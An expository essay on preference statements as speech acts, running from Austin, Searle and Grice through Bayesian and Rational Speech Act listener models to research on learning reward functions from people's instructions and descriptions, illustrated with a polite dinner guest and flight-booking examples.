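# Preference Statements as Communicative and Strategic Acts

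## What people do when they say what they want

A preference statement is anything a person says or writes about what they want, like or value, such as a restaurant order, an answer to a pollster, a star rating or a New Year's resolution. Philosophers of language, linguists, economists and survey researchers study such statements, and so do people who build machines that learn what users want from what users tell them. All of them need some assumption about why people make these statements. The simplest assumption, that people are describing their preferences, is right often enough to be useful. But people also talk about their wants to ask for things, to bargain, to be polite, to show loyalty or to look good, and anyone who hopes to learn a preference from a statement has to allow for this.

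A dinner guest who is offered a second helping says, "No, I'm fine." He may have eaten enough. He may still be hungry but think it greedy to accept the first offer, or he may have noticed that the dish is nearly empty and the children have not had seconds. He may dislike the stew and prefer not to discuss it, or he may want to go home. In some households, the host is expected to insist and the guest to give in, so both know that the first "no" settles nothing. The guest's *private preference* is the one he would act on or state if no audience could learn of it. His *motive* is what he hopes to achieve by speaking, apart from describing that preference. His answer depends on both.

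A *direct report* is a statement whose only function is to describe the speaker's preference accurately, and the direct-report view treats every preference statement as one. The draft paper *How We Do Things with Surveys*, which argues that a survey is a kind of conversation, compares this view to a vending machine. The interviewer enters a code, and the machine delivers the item from the matching slot in the respondent's mind. The slot may be empty ("don't know"), the interviewer may press the wrong button by writing a bad question, or the mechanism may jam when the respondent misunderstands, but the machine never delivers gum instead of chips because of how the customer paid. The paper grants that this view is good enough for a question about someone's age. The alternative view treats a statement as an action that the speaker chooses over other available actions for its effects. Informing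 the listener is one of those effects, and often the main one, so this view includes direct reports as a special case.

### Words, acts and effects

The alternative view owes most to the philosopher J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), which challenges an old assumption in philosophy that to say something is "always and simply to state something". Austin's first counterexamples are sentences that look like statements but plainly are not, such as "I do" at a wedding, "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth", and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". Someone who says "I bet" in the right circumstances is making a bet rather than describing one, and nobody could sensibly reply "that's false".

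Austin distinguishes ways in which an act performed by speaking can go wrong. If the groom already has a wife, his "I do" misfires and no marriage takes place. If someone says "I promise" without intending to keep the promise, they have still promised, but in bad faith. Austin quotes Hippolytus, in the Greek tragedy, who says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Treating a promise as a report on an inner event, Austin observes, gives an excuse to Hippolytus, the bigamist and the man who will not pay his bets. Similarly, a hungry guest who says "no" when offered a dish has still declined it, so the host may clear it away and the guest cannot complain afterwards that he wanted some.

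"I'm fine" differs from "I bet", though, since it can be true or false as well as doing something. Austin ran into many sentences of this mixed kind, gave up on a clean division between stating and doing, and asked instead what a person does in issuing any utterance at all. He distinguished three acts:

- The *locutionary* act is uttering certain words with a certain sense and reference. The guest says that he is fine, meaning by this that he needs no more food.
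- The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does *in* saying the words. The guest declines an offer; in another setting he might be reassuring a worried host.
- The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them. The host relaxes, or puts the lid on the pot, or thinks well of her guest's manners.

Austin gives a rough test for separating illocutionary acts from the effects of speaking. A speaker can make an illocutionary act explicit by naming it, as in "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but can't produce an effect this way, so we don't say "I convince you that". Similarly, a guest who is offered food can say "I decline" but not "I hereby strike you as modest". Declining relies on a convention that both people know, while seeming modest depends on how the host takes the refusal, and a guest who says "no" to look modest can easily insult the cook instead.

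A listener can know what a speaker's words mean without knowing which act the speaker is performing. Austin's example is "It is going to charge", which a listener can understand perfectly without knowing whether it was meant as a warning. He used the term "descriptive fallacy" for the habit of treating utterances as plain statements of fact when the speaker meant them only partly that way, or not at all. Applying the direct-report view to every statement about wants is an example of this fallacy.

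### From a stated want to a request

"I want the salt" is grammatically a statement about the speaker, but at the table it works as a request. The philosopher John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, discussed a similar sentence in 1975, "I want you to do it". The university lecture notes *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025) present it as his example of a request in the form of a statement. According to a summary of his account in the bibliography of the publisher John Benjamins, the speaker performs two illocutionary acts at once. The speaker makes the request, which is the primary act, by means of a secondary act, the literal statement about a want, and the sentence keeps its ordinary meaning.

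Only sentences with an obvious relation to the conditions for making a request can be used to make one indirectly. "Can you reach the salt?" is about whether the hearer is able to comply, and a request makes little sense if he is not. "I want the salt" is about another condition, that a person making a sincere request wants the thing requested. The speaker may therefore be truthfully reporting a want and also asking for the salt. A hearer who replied only "how interesting" would have understood the words but missed the request.

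Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how the hearer gets from the one act to the other, and most later models build on his explanation. People who talk with each other normally share some purpose, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and, though Grice was less sure of this, no more; say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for; be relevant; and be clear, brief and orderly. When a remark seems to breach a maxim, the hearer asks what the speaker would have to think for the remark to be cooperative after all. If the speaker can expect the hearer to work that out, the speaker has *implicated* it, or conveyed it without saying it.

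His best-known example is a teacher's reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader reasons that the teacher is not refusing to cooperate, or he would not have written. He must know more than this, because the pupil is his own, and he knows that the reader wants more. So he must wish to convey something he is reluctant to write down, most likely that the pupil is no good at philosophy. A guest who praises the bread when asked how he liked the stew relies on the same reasoning.

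Two details in Grice's account matter for inferring preferences from statements. First, he distinguishes flouting a maxim from quietly violating it. The teacher flouts a maxim expecting the reader to notice the gap, and his message depends on the reader doing so. A speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead. The polite guest can be doing either with the same words. If he and the host both know the ritual of refusing once, his "no" deceives nobody, but if only he knows it, the host is left with a false belief. Second, several different suppositions may each make the speaker appear cooperative again, and Grice accepts that the speaker has then implicated an open-ended "either this or that or something else". This kind of reasoning therefore narrows the possible meanings but often leaves more than one.

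Grice wrote his maxims as if the purpose of talk were the most effective exchange of information. He called this too narrow and said the scheme should extend to purposes such as influencing or directing what others do. He also mentioned "Be polite" as a further maxim that speakers normally observe and that can generate implicatures, but did not develop it.

### Stating a want as taking on a commitment

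Searle's explanation needs a second speech act on top of the literal one. In *Performing A Wish*, the linguists Condoravdi and Lauer (2009) try to explain what people do with the verb "want" without that second act. A mother who says "I want you to clean your room before playing" gives a command. A doctor who says "I want you to take these pills for a week" gives advice. A collaborator who says "I want you to write this up before our next meeting" makes a request. On their analysis, each speaker only asserts a desire as a matter of linguistic convention, and the command, advice or request follows from what both parties already take for granted.

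In every case, the statement of preference must tell the hearer something new, the outcome must still be open, and the hearer must be able to bring it about. A command also requires authority. For example, a mother and her child both accept that if he believes she prefers some outcome within his control, he is obliged to bring it about. When she tells him that she prefers a clean room, they can deduce that he is obliged to clean it. Advice doesn't require authority, but the speaker and hearer must share a goal and be discussing how to reach it, and the speaker must have no private stake in the matter. If a doctor and patient are discussing how he can recover, and the doctor wants him to take certain pills, he can conclude that they are a good way to get well, since nothing else would explain the doctor's preference.

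Condoravdi and Lauer analyze invitations such as "No, really, I want you to take the last cigarette." Both people know that the hearer would like the cigarette, but he is unsure whether the speaker minds and is considerate enough not to take it if she does. Her statement removes the only obstacle, so he can act on his own desire. Condoravdi and Lauer think that a want-sentence can work as an invitation only where it is common knowledge that the hearer wants the thing. If they are right, a host who answers a guest's "No, I'm fine" with "No, really, I want you to have it" is assuming that his "no" didn't report what he wants. If he is in fact full, her sentence becomes a request that he eat.

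Condoravdi and Lauer (2011), in *Performative Verbs and Performative Acts*, argue that someone who says "I want you to sign the report now!" can thereby commit herself publicly to a preference for the signing. In their sense, a commitment is always a commitment to act, so she has to behave as though she prefers the signing, whatever she privately feels. They define taking on a commitment as ruling out any future in which the speaker fails to act accordingly, nothing has voided the commitment, and she still counts as having violated nothing. For example, a dinner guest who has declined soup can still reach for the ladle, but he now owes the table an "actually, I've changed my mind", which he would not have owed before he declined.

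A guest who has said "no" to more food has a reason to keep acting as if he has had enough. If he leaves the dish alone for the rest of the evening, that gives the listener only weak evidence that the "no" was true, because his restraint comes partly from having said it.

On this account, a want-sentence commits the speaker to such a preference only "in the right context". The theory was worked out for explicit performatives such as "I promise" and then for imperatives, so it should be applied to want-sentences with caution. *Imperatives* (Condoravdi and Lauer, 2012) takes from earlier work a contrast that supports this caution. If someone says "I want you to give me an aspirin!", one can answer "No, you don't, you are lying." That answer makes no sense as a reply to "Give me an aspirin!" A speaker who uses the imperative takes on a commitment without claiming anything that could be false,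 while a speaker who says "I want" also makes a claim about herself.

"Want" also differs from imperatives in that a person can use it to express conflicting desires without contradiction. Someone can say that she wants it to rain tomorrow, so that the picnic gets cancelled, and also that she doesn't want it to rain, so that she can go hiking. If she says "Please, rain!" and then "Please, don't rain!", it sounds like she has changed her mind. Condoravdi and Lauer explain this with the idea of an *effective preference*, one that belongs to the consistent ranking a person arrives at after settling their conflicting desires, and on which they act. Imperatives express effective preferences, while "want" can express any of the desires that went into the ranking. So a guest may truthfully say that he wants more stew and that he wants to lose weight, and the host still does not know whether he would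 take more if it were offered.

### Three causes of a false statement

So far the guest has known what he wants and chosen what to say about it. Preference statements can also be false for other reasons.

A speaker may *mislead* by choosing words for their effect, as the hungry guest does when he says "no". *How We Do Things with Surveys* gives the example of people who tell a pollster that they voted when they did not, perhaps to convey that they are the sort of people who do their civic duty. Whether anyone is deceived depends on the listener, as with the ritual refusal.

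A speaker may not know her own preference. Ordinary language allows for this. Condoravdi and Lauer point out that a therapist can say to a client, "You do not know it yet, but you want to leave your husband." A client who had sincerely told her friends that she did not want to leave would have said something false and misled them by accident.

A speaker may also *form* the preference while answering, having had none before the question. *How We Do Things with Surveys* credits the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 work with the standard account of such answers. In his model, people who lack a settled attitude construct a response from whatever considerations come to mind. The paper compares this to an arcade claw-crane game, where the prize depends on the jumble in the box and where the claw happens to land. Such an answer is false only in the sense that it describes no prior or lasting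 preference, and the same person may give a different one a week later.

A stated preference can be unreliable because the speaker is misleading the listener, is mistaken about himself, or had no view until somebody asked. Only the first involves choosing words for effect, so privacy removes a reason to mislead but does nothing about the other two causes. All three can affect a single answer. A guest offered more of a dish he is trying for the first time might make up his mind just before he speaks, guess wrongly how he will feel after eating it, and then adjust his answer to be polite.

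### What the listener may conclude

The host cannot see the guest's appetite, only hear his answer. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says what she may conclude. She needs a *prior*, the probability she gave to his being hungry before he spoke, and a *speaker model*, the probability of each thing he might say given his preference, his motive and the situation. Write "hungry" for a guest who wants more and "sated" for one who does not. Then

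$$P(\text{hungry} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{P(\text{no} \mid \text{hungry})\,P(\text{hungry})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{hungry})\,P(\text{hungry}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{sated})\,P(\text{sated})}$$

Suppose her prior probability that he is hungry is 0.5, and that guests report their appetites directly, with occasional slips. A sated guest says "no" with probability 0.95 and a hungry one with probability 0.05. By the rule, the probability that he is still hungry after saying "no" is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.475) = 0.05, so she can be fairly sure that he has had enough.

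If hungry guests say "no" more often out of politeness, with probability 0.6, and nothing else changes, the chance that a guest who says "no" is hungry becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.475), or 0.39. She learns only a little from the "no". She would learn far more from a "yes", because a hungry guest now says it with probability 0.4 and a sated one with probability 0.05, which raises the chance of hunger to 0.89. In general, a statement is stronger evidence when the speaker had a known motive to say the opposite.

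The 0.89 is slightly lower than the 0.95 that a "yes" would give among guests who report directly, because of the assumption that one sated guest in twenty accepts anyway. If manners also kept sated guests from accepting, so that only one in a hundred did, a "yes" would raise the probability to 0.98.

The host's conclusion also depends on her prior. If she starts with a 0.8 chance that the guest is hungry, because the guest has cycled all afternoon, she should still put the chance at 0.72 after the polite "no", and offering again is sensible.

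*Informativeness* is how much a statement reduces uncertainty about the private preference for a listener who interprets it correctly. It can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The host starts with exactly one bit of uncertainty. Averaged over both possible answers, a guest who reports directly removes about 0.71 bits and the polite guest about 0.14. Politeness in this example reduces the information by four fifths, even though the host knows exactly how polite her guests are.

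A host who does not know that people may say "no" out of politeness will infer a probability of 0.05 when the correct value is 0.39. She is a *literal learner*, who updates as if every statement were a direct report of the speaker's preferences. A *pragmatic learner* asks which preferences and motives would have led the speaker to choose this statement over the alternatives. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in their model of the speaker.

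### Where a speaker model comes from

The figure of 0.6 was simply made up. To derive such numbers, modellers usually treat the speaker as a *noisy-rational* chooser, who tends to pick the utterance that serves him best and does so more reliably the more is at stake. The usual formula is the *softmax* rule. If $U(u;s)$ is the utility of utterance $u$ to a speaker in state $s$, then

$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, U(u;s))}{\sum_{u'} \exp(\alpha\, U(u';s))}$$

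where the sum runs over everything he could have said. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strictly he follows his own interest. At $\alpha = 0$ he picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows he comes ever closer to always choosing the best option. With $\alpha = 1$, a hungry guest says "no" with probability 0.6 if "no" is worth about 0.41 units more to him than "yes", the embarrassment of asking for more having slightly outweighed the stew. Raise $\alpha$ to 5, with the same utilities, and he says it with probability 0.88.

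The Rational Speech Act framework combines softmax choice with Grice's idea that speaker and hearer reason about each other. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its basic version, which goes back to work by Frank and Goodman in 2012. It has three layers. At the bottom is a *literal listener*, $L_0$, who rules out the states in which the utterance is false and otherwise keeps her prior:

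$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\, P(s)$$

Here $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in state $s$ and 0 if it is false, and $\propto$ means "proportional to", so that one rescales the results to sum to one. Above her is a *speaker*, $S_1$, who chooses by softmax and wants the literal listener to end up believing the truth, at little effort:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

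where $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length. At the top a *pragmatic listener*, $L_1$, applies Bayes' rule with that speaker as her speaker model:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\, P(s)$$

The standard example is a guessing game. A blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table, and the speaker may use one word to pick out one of them. He says "blue". The literal listener thinks the two blue objects are equally likely. The pragmatic listener considers what he would have said for each object. If he meant the circle, "circle" would identify it for certain, while "blue" would give a literal listener only an even chance, so with $\alpha = 1$ and equal costs he would say "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. If he meant the blue square, "blue" and "square" would work equally well, so he would say "blue" half the time. Weighing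 one half against one third, the pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. This inference is an implicature, but her prior can outweigh it. If she already thought the circle more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square, she will still think the circle more likely after hearing "blue".

Scontras and colleagues show how closely this model follows Grice. If the literal listener starts out treating every state as equally likely, the speaker's rule splits into three factors. The first is whether the utterance is true (Quality), the second is larger when the utterance is true in fewer states (Quantity), and the third is smaller when the utterance takes more effort to produce (Manner). Because the factors are multiplied, a false utterance scores zero however brief or precise it is. The framework also covers speakers who are unsure of the state,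 such as the guest who does not know his own appetite. They prefer the utterance that brings the listener's beliefs closest to their own.

The same arithmetic applies to wants. Suppose the guest is equally likely to be full, to want a little more, or to want a lot more. He can say "no thanks", "I'd have some more" (true if he wants any more), or "I'd love a big plate" (true only if he wants a lot more). If he says "I'd have some more", the pragmatic listener assigns a probability of 0.75 to his wanting only a little more, since a very hungry guest would probably have asked for the big plate.

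The basic model fails for the polite guest. Suppose "no" is true only of a sated guest and "yes" only of a hungry one. A literal listener who hears "no" is then certain that the guest is sated. For a hungry speaker who cares only about being understood, "no" has a utility of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, so he never says it. The pragmatic listener therefore also concludes that the guest is certainly sated, which is further from the correct probability of 0.39 than the estimate of the host who took him at his word and allowed for slips. She reasons about his choice of words but assumes that he wants only to be understood. The model can produce a hungry guest who says "no" six times in ten only if the speaker's utility includes another term, for what the host will think of him.

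## Speakers who want to be understood: inferring preferences from the choice of words

A traveller who tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has little reason to be polite about it or to impress anyone. She wants the assistant to book the right flight, and she may also want it to learn her tastes so that it can book the next one without asking. This cooperation makes her preferences easier to infer than the polite dinner guest's, but her request shows only which flight she wants today, not why. Next week the only JetBlue flight may cost twice as much as the others. To choose for her then, the assistant needs an estimate of her *reward function*, a numerical representation of how much she values each outcome.

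Researchers first estimated reward functions from what people did. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. Researchers who added language mostly used commands, which the learner translated into actions before applying the same method. This translation discards the information in the speaker's choice of words, since a traveller could have asked for the same flight in other words.

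### Statements as choices among alternatives

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one recipe for learning from nearly anything a person does around a robot, including demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts, pushing the robot's arm aside, switching it off and giving it instructions. The learner needs two ingredients. The *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have done, including what she did. The *grounding* $\psi$ maps each of these options to the robot behaviour it would bring about, because a reward function puts values on behaviour and not on sentences or button presses. The learner then assumes that the person chose by the softmax rule:

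$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a course of behaviour, $r(\xi)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function given the choice. Jeon and colleagues justify using softmax on the grounds that, if we know only how far a person falls short of the best option on average, it is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions.

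When a person compares two attempts, the choice set is explicit because she sees both. With an off switch, the learner has to supply the set: she could press the button or leave it alone. If she presses it, the robot freezes where it stands; otherwise, it finishes what it was doing. A press is therefore evidence that freezing was better than the robot's plan.

For language, the choice set is the set of instructions the person might have given, and the grounding assigns equal probability to every behaviour consistent with a given instruction. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot that never moves perfectly obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted a motionless robot would probably have asked for one. The researchers point out that, for language, their method is equivalent to the Rational Speech Act model.

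Suppose, for example, that a person is equally likely to want a robot to stay where it is or to walk round a lake, and that the behaviour she wants is worth 1 to her and the other 0. She can say "Stay there", which permits only staying, or "Don't go into the water", which permits both. The second sentence is worth 0.5 to her whichever she wants. With $\beta = 2$, she says it with probability 0.27 if she wants the robot to stay, because "Stay there" would serve her better, and with probability 0.73 if she wants it to walk round. A robot that hears "Don't go into the water" should therefore give walking round a probability of 0.73.

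### Sentences the speaker could have used

That 0.73 depends heavily on what else the person could have said, even when her sentence and her wishes stay the same. If we add "Don't move", a paraphrase of "Stay there", to the choice set, the figure rises to 0.79, because softmax counts the two phrasings as separate options. If we instead add "Walk round the lake", it falls to 0.5. A person who wants the walk now has a better way to ask for it, so "Don't go into the water" is equally likely whichever of the two she wants, and the robot learns nothing about which it is.

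Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. An implicit choice set lets a learner benefit from a person's search over options that nobody could list on a screen, but the learner doesn't observe the set and can get it wrong. The problem is especially bad for language, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited and most are not realistic options for a given speaker at a given moment. She may not think of the most exact phrase, may find it too long, or may doubt that the machine would understand it. A learner that assumes she could have chosen any sentence will read too much into her failure to use the best one.

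The choice set usually includes silence too. Someone who tells a cleaning robot to avoid the rug could have said nothing. Her instruction suggests that she expected the robot to cross the rug and minded enough to make the effort to speak. If the robot crosses the rug and she says nothing, that is some evidence that she doesn't mind, but only if she was paying attention and knew she could object.

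Jeon and colleagues studied a related choice, between different kinds of feedback. In their simulation, a person watches a robot head for a goal near some lava and can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction runs through the lava, so she usually switches the robot off. A learner that accounts for her option to correct the robot becomes more confident that lava is bad. In another layout, a correction works better, and choosing it over the off switch shows how much she cares about reaching the goal. The learner that used this extra information made better choices in new layouts. But when the simulated person picked a kind of feedback at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate drew badly wrong conclusions. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping that assumption for people who choose poorly between kinds of feedback. Their simulation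 did not include language as an option. People may well speak to a robot rather than guide its arm simply because their hands are full, so I expect the choice to speak to carry less information than the simulation suggests.

### Asking for a flight and describing a taste

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) presents a speaker model for requests like the traveller's. Suppose the flight she wants is both the only JetBlue flight on the list and the most expensive. Perhaps she likes JetBlue, or she likes expensive flights because they tend to be more comfortable and her employer pays. Either preference would lead her to book the same flight, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, her choice leaves each with a probability of 0.5. But she said "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would have identified it equally well, which is some evidence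 that she cares about the airline.

In the model, a speaker with tastes $\theta$ who faces a list of options $M$ produces an utterance $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \lambda\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The first term covers words that get the listener to pick the right flight now. It combines the probability that she wants each flight with the probability that she would use these words to pick it out. The second term covers words that describe her tastes, whatever flights are on the list. The weight $\lambda$ measures how much of her speech serves the immediate booking.

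Both phrases identify the flight equally well, so the first term is 0.5 whichever taste she has. Suppose a JetBlue enthusiast describing her tastes says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.9, and a lover of expensive flights describing hers says it with probability 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the enthusiast's overall probability of saying it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and the other traveller's is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. The assistant should then give "likes JetBlue" a probability of 0.7. That probability would stay at 0.5 if the assistant assumed she cared only about today's booking, and would rise to 0.9 if it assumed she was only describing her tastes.

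If the same thing happens on her next trip, the probability rises to 0.84 under the model's assumption that her two statements are independent given her tastes. But Lin and colleagues found that speakers tend to mention the same prominent features round after round, so the assistant may learn less from a second "JetBlue" than the calculation implies.

To test the model, they collected a dataset called FlightPref. Pairs of online workers played a game in which one, the user, received a hidden set of preferences over eight flight features, such as carrier, price and number of stops. The other, the assistant, had to book the user's favourite of three flights in each of six rounds. After the first round, the assistant could guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20, so users benefited from teaching the assistant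 their preferences early. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some were useful only for the current list of flights ("i like the flight that is $64"), some were general ("anything but american"), and many fell in between ("one stop that is short").

The researchers then gave the recorded utterances to a learner and tested its estimate of the user's preferences on 1,000 random sets of three new flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. A learner that used only the flight each utterance referred to, as earlier methods did, picked the best flight 52.8% of the time. One that treated utterances only as descriptions of tastes was right 57.8% of the time, and the combined model, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, was right 59.1% of the time. A learner given the exact weights of three randomly chosen features, but not the other five, would score 60.2%.

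So most of the improvement over the earlier approach came from treating the words as descriptions. Including the choice of flight added 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant gain. The words helped most in the first rounds, because users tended to mention the features they cared about most. The choices helped more later, because each choice from a new list gave evidence about all the features, even those the users never mentioned.

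A single value of $\lambda$ also suits some utterances badly. "The cheaper the better" does little more than identify a flight, whereas another user explained at length which airlines to avoid and how much she liked long stopovers. Lin and colleagues calculated that a learner that picked the better of the two simple methods in every round would reach 62.9%, but their own learner had no way to determine which method was better.

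When the researchers stopped comparing each utterance with its alternatives and instead mapped words directly to preferences, accuracy fell to 53.6% or 52.7%, depending on the method. As a practical compromise, they limited the alternatives to the distinct utterances in the training data that were shorter than eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and contained no digits. This limit would exclude the request for the $64 flight.

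These results come from speakers at their most cooperative. The workers were pretending to have preferences assigned by the researchers, so they had nothing to hide. The learner was also tested on the 91 games in which the pairs had scored highest. The absolute accuracies are dated, too. The learner relied on BERT, a small language model by later standards, and the component that matched utterances to flights was correct only 74% of the time.

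### Speaking for now or for later

The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ by hand. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) proposed that a speaker leans one way or the other depending on how long the listener will have to manage alone. Their speaker is a guide advising a tourist who picks mushrooms. A mushroom's value depends on its colour and texture. Green adds two points, spots add one and blue subtracts two. The guide can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "spots are worth +1". A literal learner follows an instruction if that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random.

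The guide's *horizon* $H$ is the number of patches the tourist will visit, of which the guide can see only the first. The value of an utterance to the guide is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\, U_{\text{future}}$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over patches he might come to later. This guide differs from the speaker in the basic Rational Speech Act model, who wants the listener to believe the truth. The guide wants the listener to do well. In one simulated case, a guide with a short horizon directs the tourist to a spotted red mushroom in front of him. With a longer horizon, the guide warns him about blue mushrooms, and with a longer one still, praises green ones, although greenness makes no difference to the choice at hand.

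People behaved much like this. The researchers analyzed 2,772 utterances by 99 participants, who advised tourists visiting one, two or four patches and chose their advice from menus. Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when he had more. The researchers then compared how well different learners would do in new patches after hearing the same advice:

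| Learner | Average reward in new patches |
|---|---|
| Takes the advice literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the horizon the participant was given | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon from the advice | 0.94 |

The last learner considers several horizons and weighs each by how well it explains the advice. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking about one patch, so the learner generalizes cautiously from it, while a description suggests a longer view. This learner did slightly better than the one that knew the true horizon, probably because participants did not follow the theory exactly. For example, a guide who knows that the tourist has four patches to visit may still talk mainly about the first. The inferred values also helped a learner that then sampled mushrooms for itself. Over 25 picks, it lost 9.55 points compared with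 perfect choices, while a learner without advice lost 12.14.

Assuming too long a horizon can harm the learner. A guide who says "take the spotted red one" may mean only that it is the best of three poor options, but a learner that expects a general lesson will conclude that such mushrooms are good everywhere. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations in which the guide considered only the visible patch but the learner assumed a longer horizon. The learner generalized too far and earned less reward than one that took the advice literally. A learner that inferred the horizon avoided this problem but drew more cautious conclusions. In the experiment with people, the learner that assumed a horizon of 4 still did better than the literal one, but its average includes many guides who were thinking about later patches.

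The experiment also exposed a fault in the speaker model. Reasoning about the guide raised the reward by 0.42 on average after an instruction but lowered it by 0.07 after a description. The model assumes that the guide cares only about results and so will sometimes exaggerate to steer the tourist to better mushrooms, for instance by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. The learner allowed for such exaggeration, but the participants nearly always told the truth, which probably explains the lower reward after descriptions. Sumers and colleagues suggest giving the speaker a preference for true statements as well as good outcomes.

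### When each side reasons about the other

In all these models, the learner reasons about a speaker who has a fairly simple listener in mind. The reasoning can go further, with the speaker anticipating a clever listener, who allows for this in turn. Some writers on AI alignment use the term *communication prior* for the assumption that a person chose their words in order to convey their meaning. One way to formalize it skips the successive rounds and describes where they might end:

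$$P(x \mid \text{“}m\text{”}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P\big(\text{“}m\text{” maximizes } P(x \mid \text{“}m\text{”}) \;\big|\; x\big)\; P_0(x \mid \text{“}m\text{”})$$

Here $x$ is what the speaker means, “$m$” is the message, $P_0$ is the listener's literal interpretation and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The listener keeps only the meanings for which this message would have been the speaker's best choice. The best choice depends on how the listener interprets messages, so $P$ appears on both sides of the equation. A solution is a *fixed point*, an interpretation that stays the same when the speaker chooses the best words for it and the listener takes this into account.

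In the guessing game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, a listener who expected softmax choice gave the blue square a probability of 0.6 after hearing "blue". If the speaker always picks the best word, "blue" can only mean the blue square, because "circle" would have identified the circle for certain. That interpretation is a fixed point, but so is one in which both players use "blue" for the circle, "square" for the blue square and "green" for the green square. Each word is still true of its object, and neither player has a reason to change. The equation alone therefore doesn't determine what "blue" means. Starting from the literal interpretation and repeating the update leads to the first solution, but this helps only if the speaker expects the listener to reason that way.

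The maximizing assumption is too strong for real speakers, since people rarely think through many rounds of "she will think that I think". A usable version would assume that people choose the words they *expect* to convey their meaning, which again requires a realistic speaker model. Supporters of the idea hope that a learner that treats everything it receives as a message, even its own program code, could correct small mistakes in its initial model of people, but they accept that this model must already be close to the truth.

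The approach also assumes cooperation at every step, so it gives the wrong reading of the polite guest, just as the basic Rational Speech Act model does. Further rounds of reasoning cannot fix this, because each one also assumes that he wants the host to know he is hungry.

### Language models and people's own preferences

In the work of 2020 to 2022, learners still relied on hand-made choice sets, and speakers expressed preferences that were not their own. Researchers have continued to use reward-rational choice. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) drew on it in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* to compare six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, most of them about movement or driving. Descriptive feedback generally gave the best results, which fits the finding that descriptions carry over well to new situations. But a program generated all the feedback, and each "description"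 was the average true reward of a group of similar situations, so the study doesn't show how well people's own sentences would work.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used the same framework for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave several reward functions equally consistent with that feedback. In the flight example, if the JetBlue flight were always the most expensive, we could not tell a preference for JetBlue from a preference for expensive flights, however many bookings we saw. Their solution is to collect feedback in several environments, chosen so that each resolves ambiguities the others leave. Words might resolve some of these ambiguities within one environment, but their study did not include language.

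Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use language for this purpose, and their participants expressed their own preferences. They observe that a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, and that nobody would attribute the choice to alphabetical order. A standard statistical model lacks this common sense, so the researchers had a language model write out reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. They condensed these reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. After each choice, participants saw in plain words what the system had inferred about them, and could accept, remove or change it.

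In two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films, restricting the learner to these dimensions improved its predictions of choices it had not yet seen. Participants' edits could improve the predictions further, and people judged the resulting profiles of themselves more accurate. The system balances the edits against choices, but it does not model why someone made an edit. It averages the edited statements and moves its estimate towards that average, so it is still a literal learner about the edits. This is probably harmless for films, but someone correcting a description of their own morals may have motives other than accuracy.

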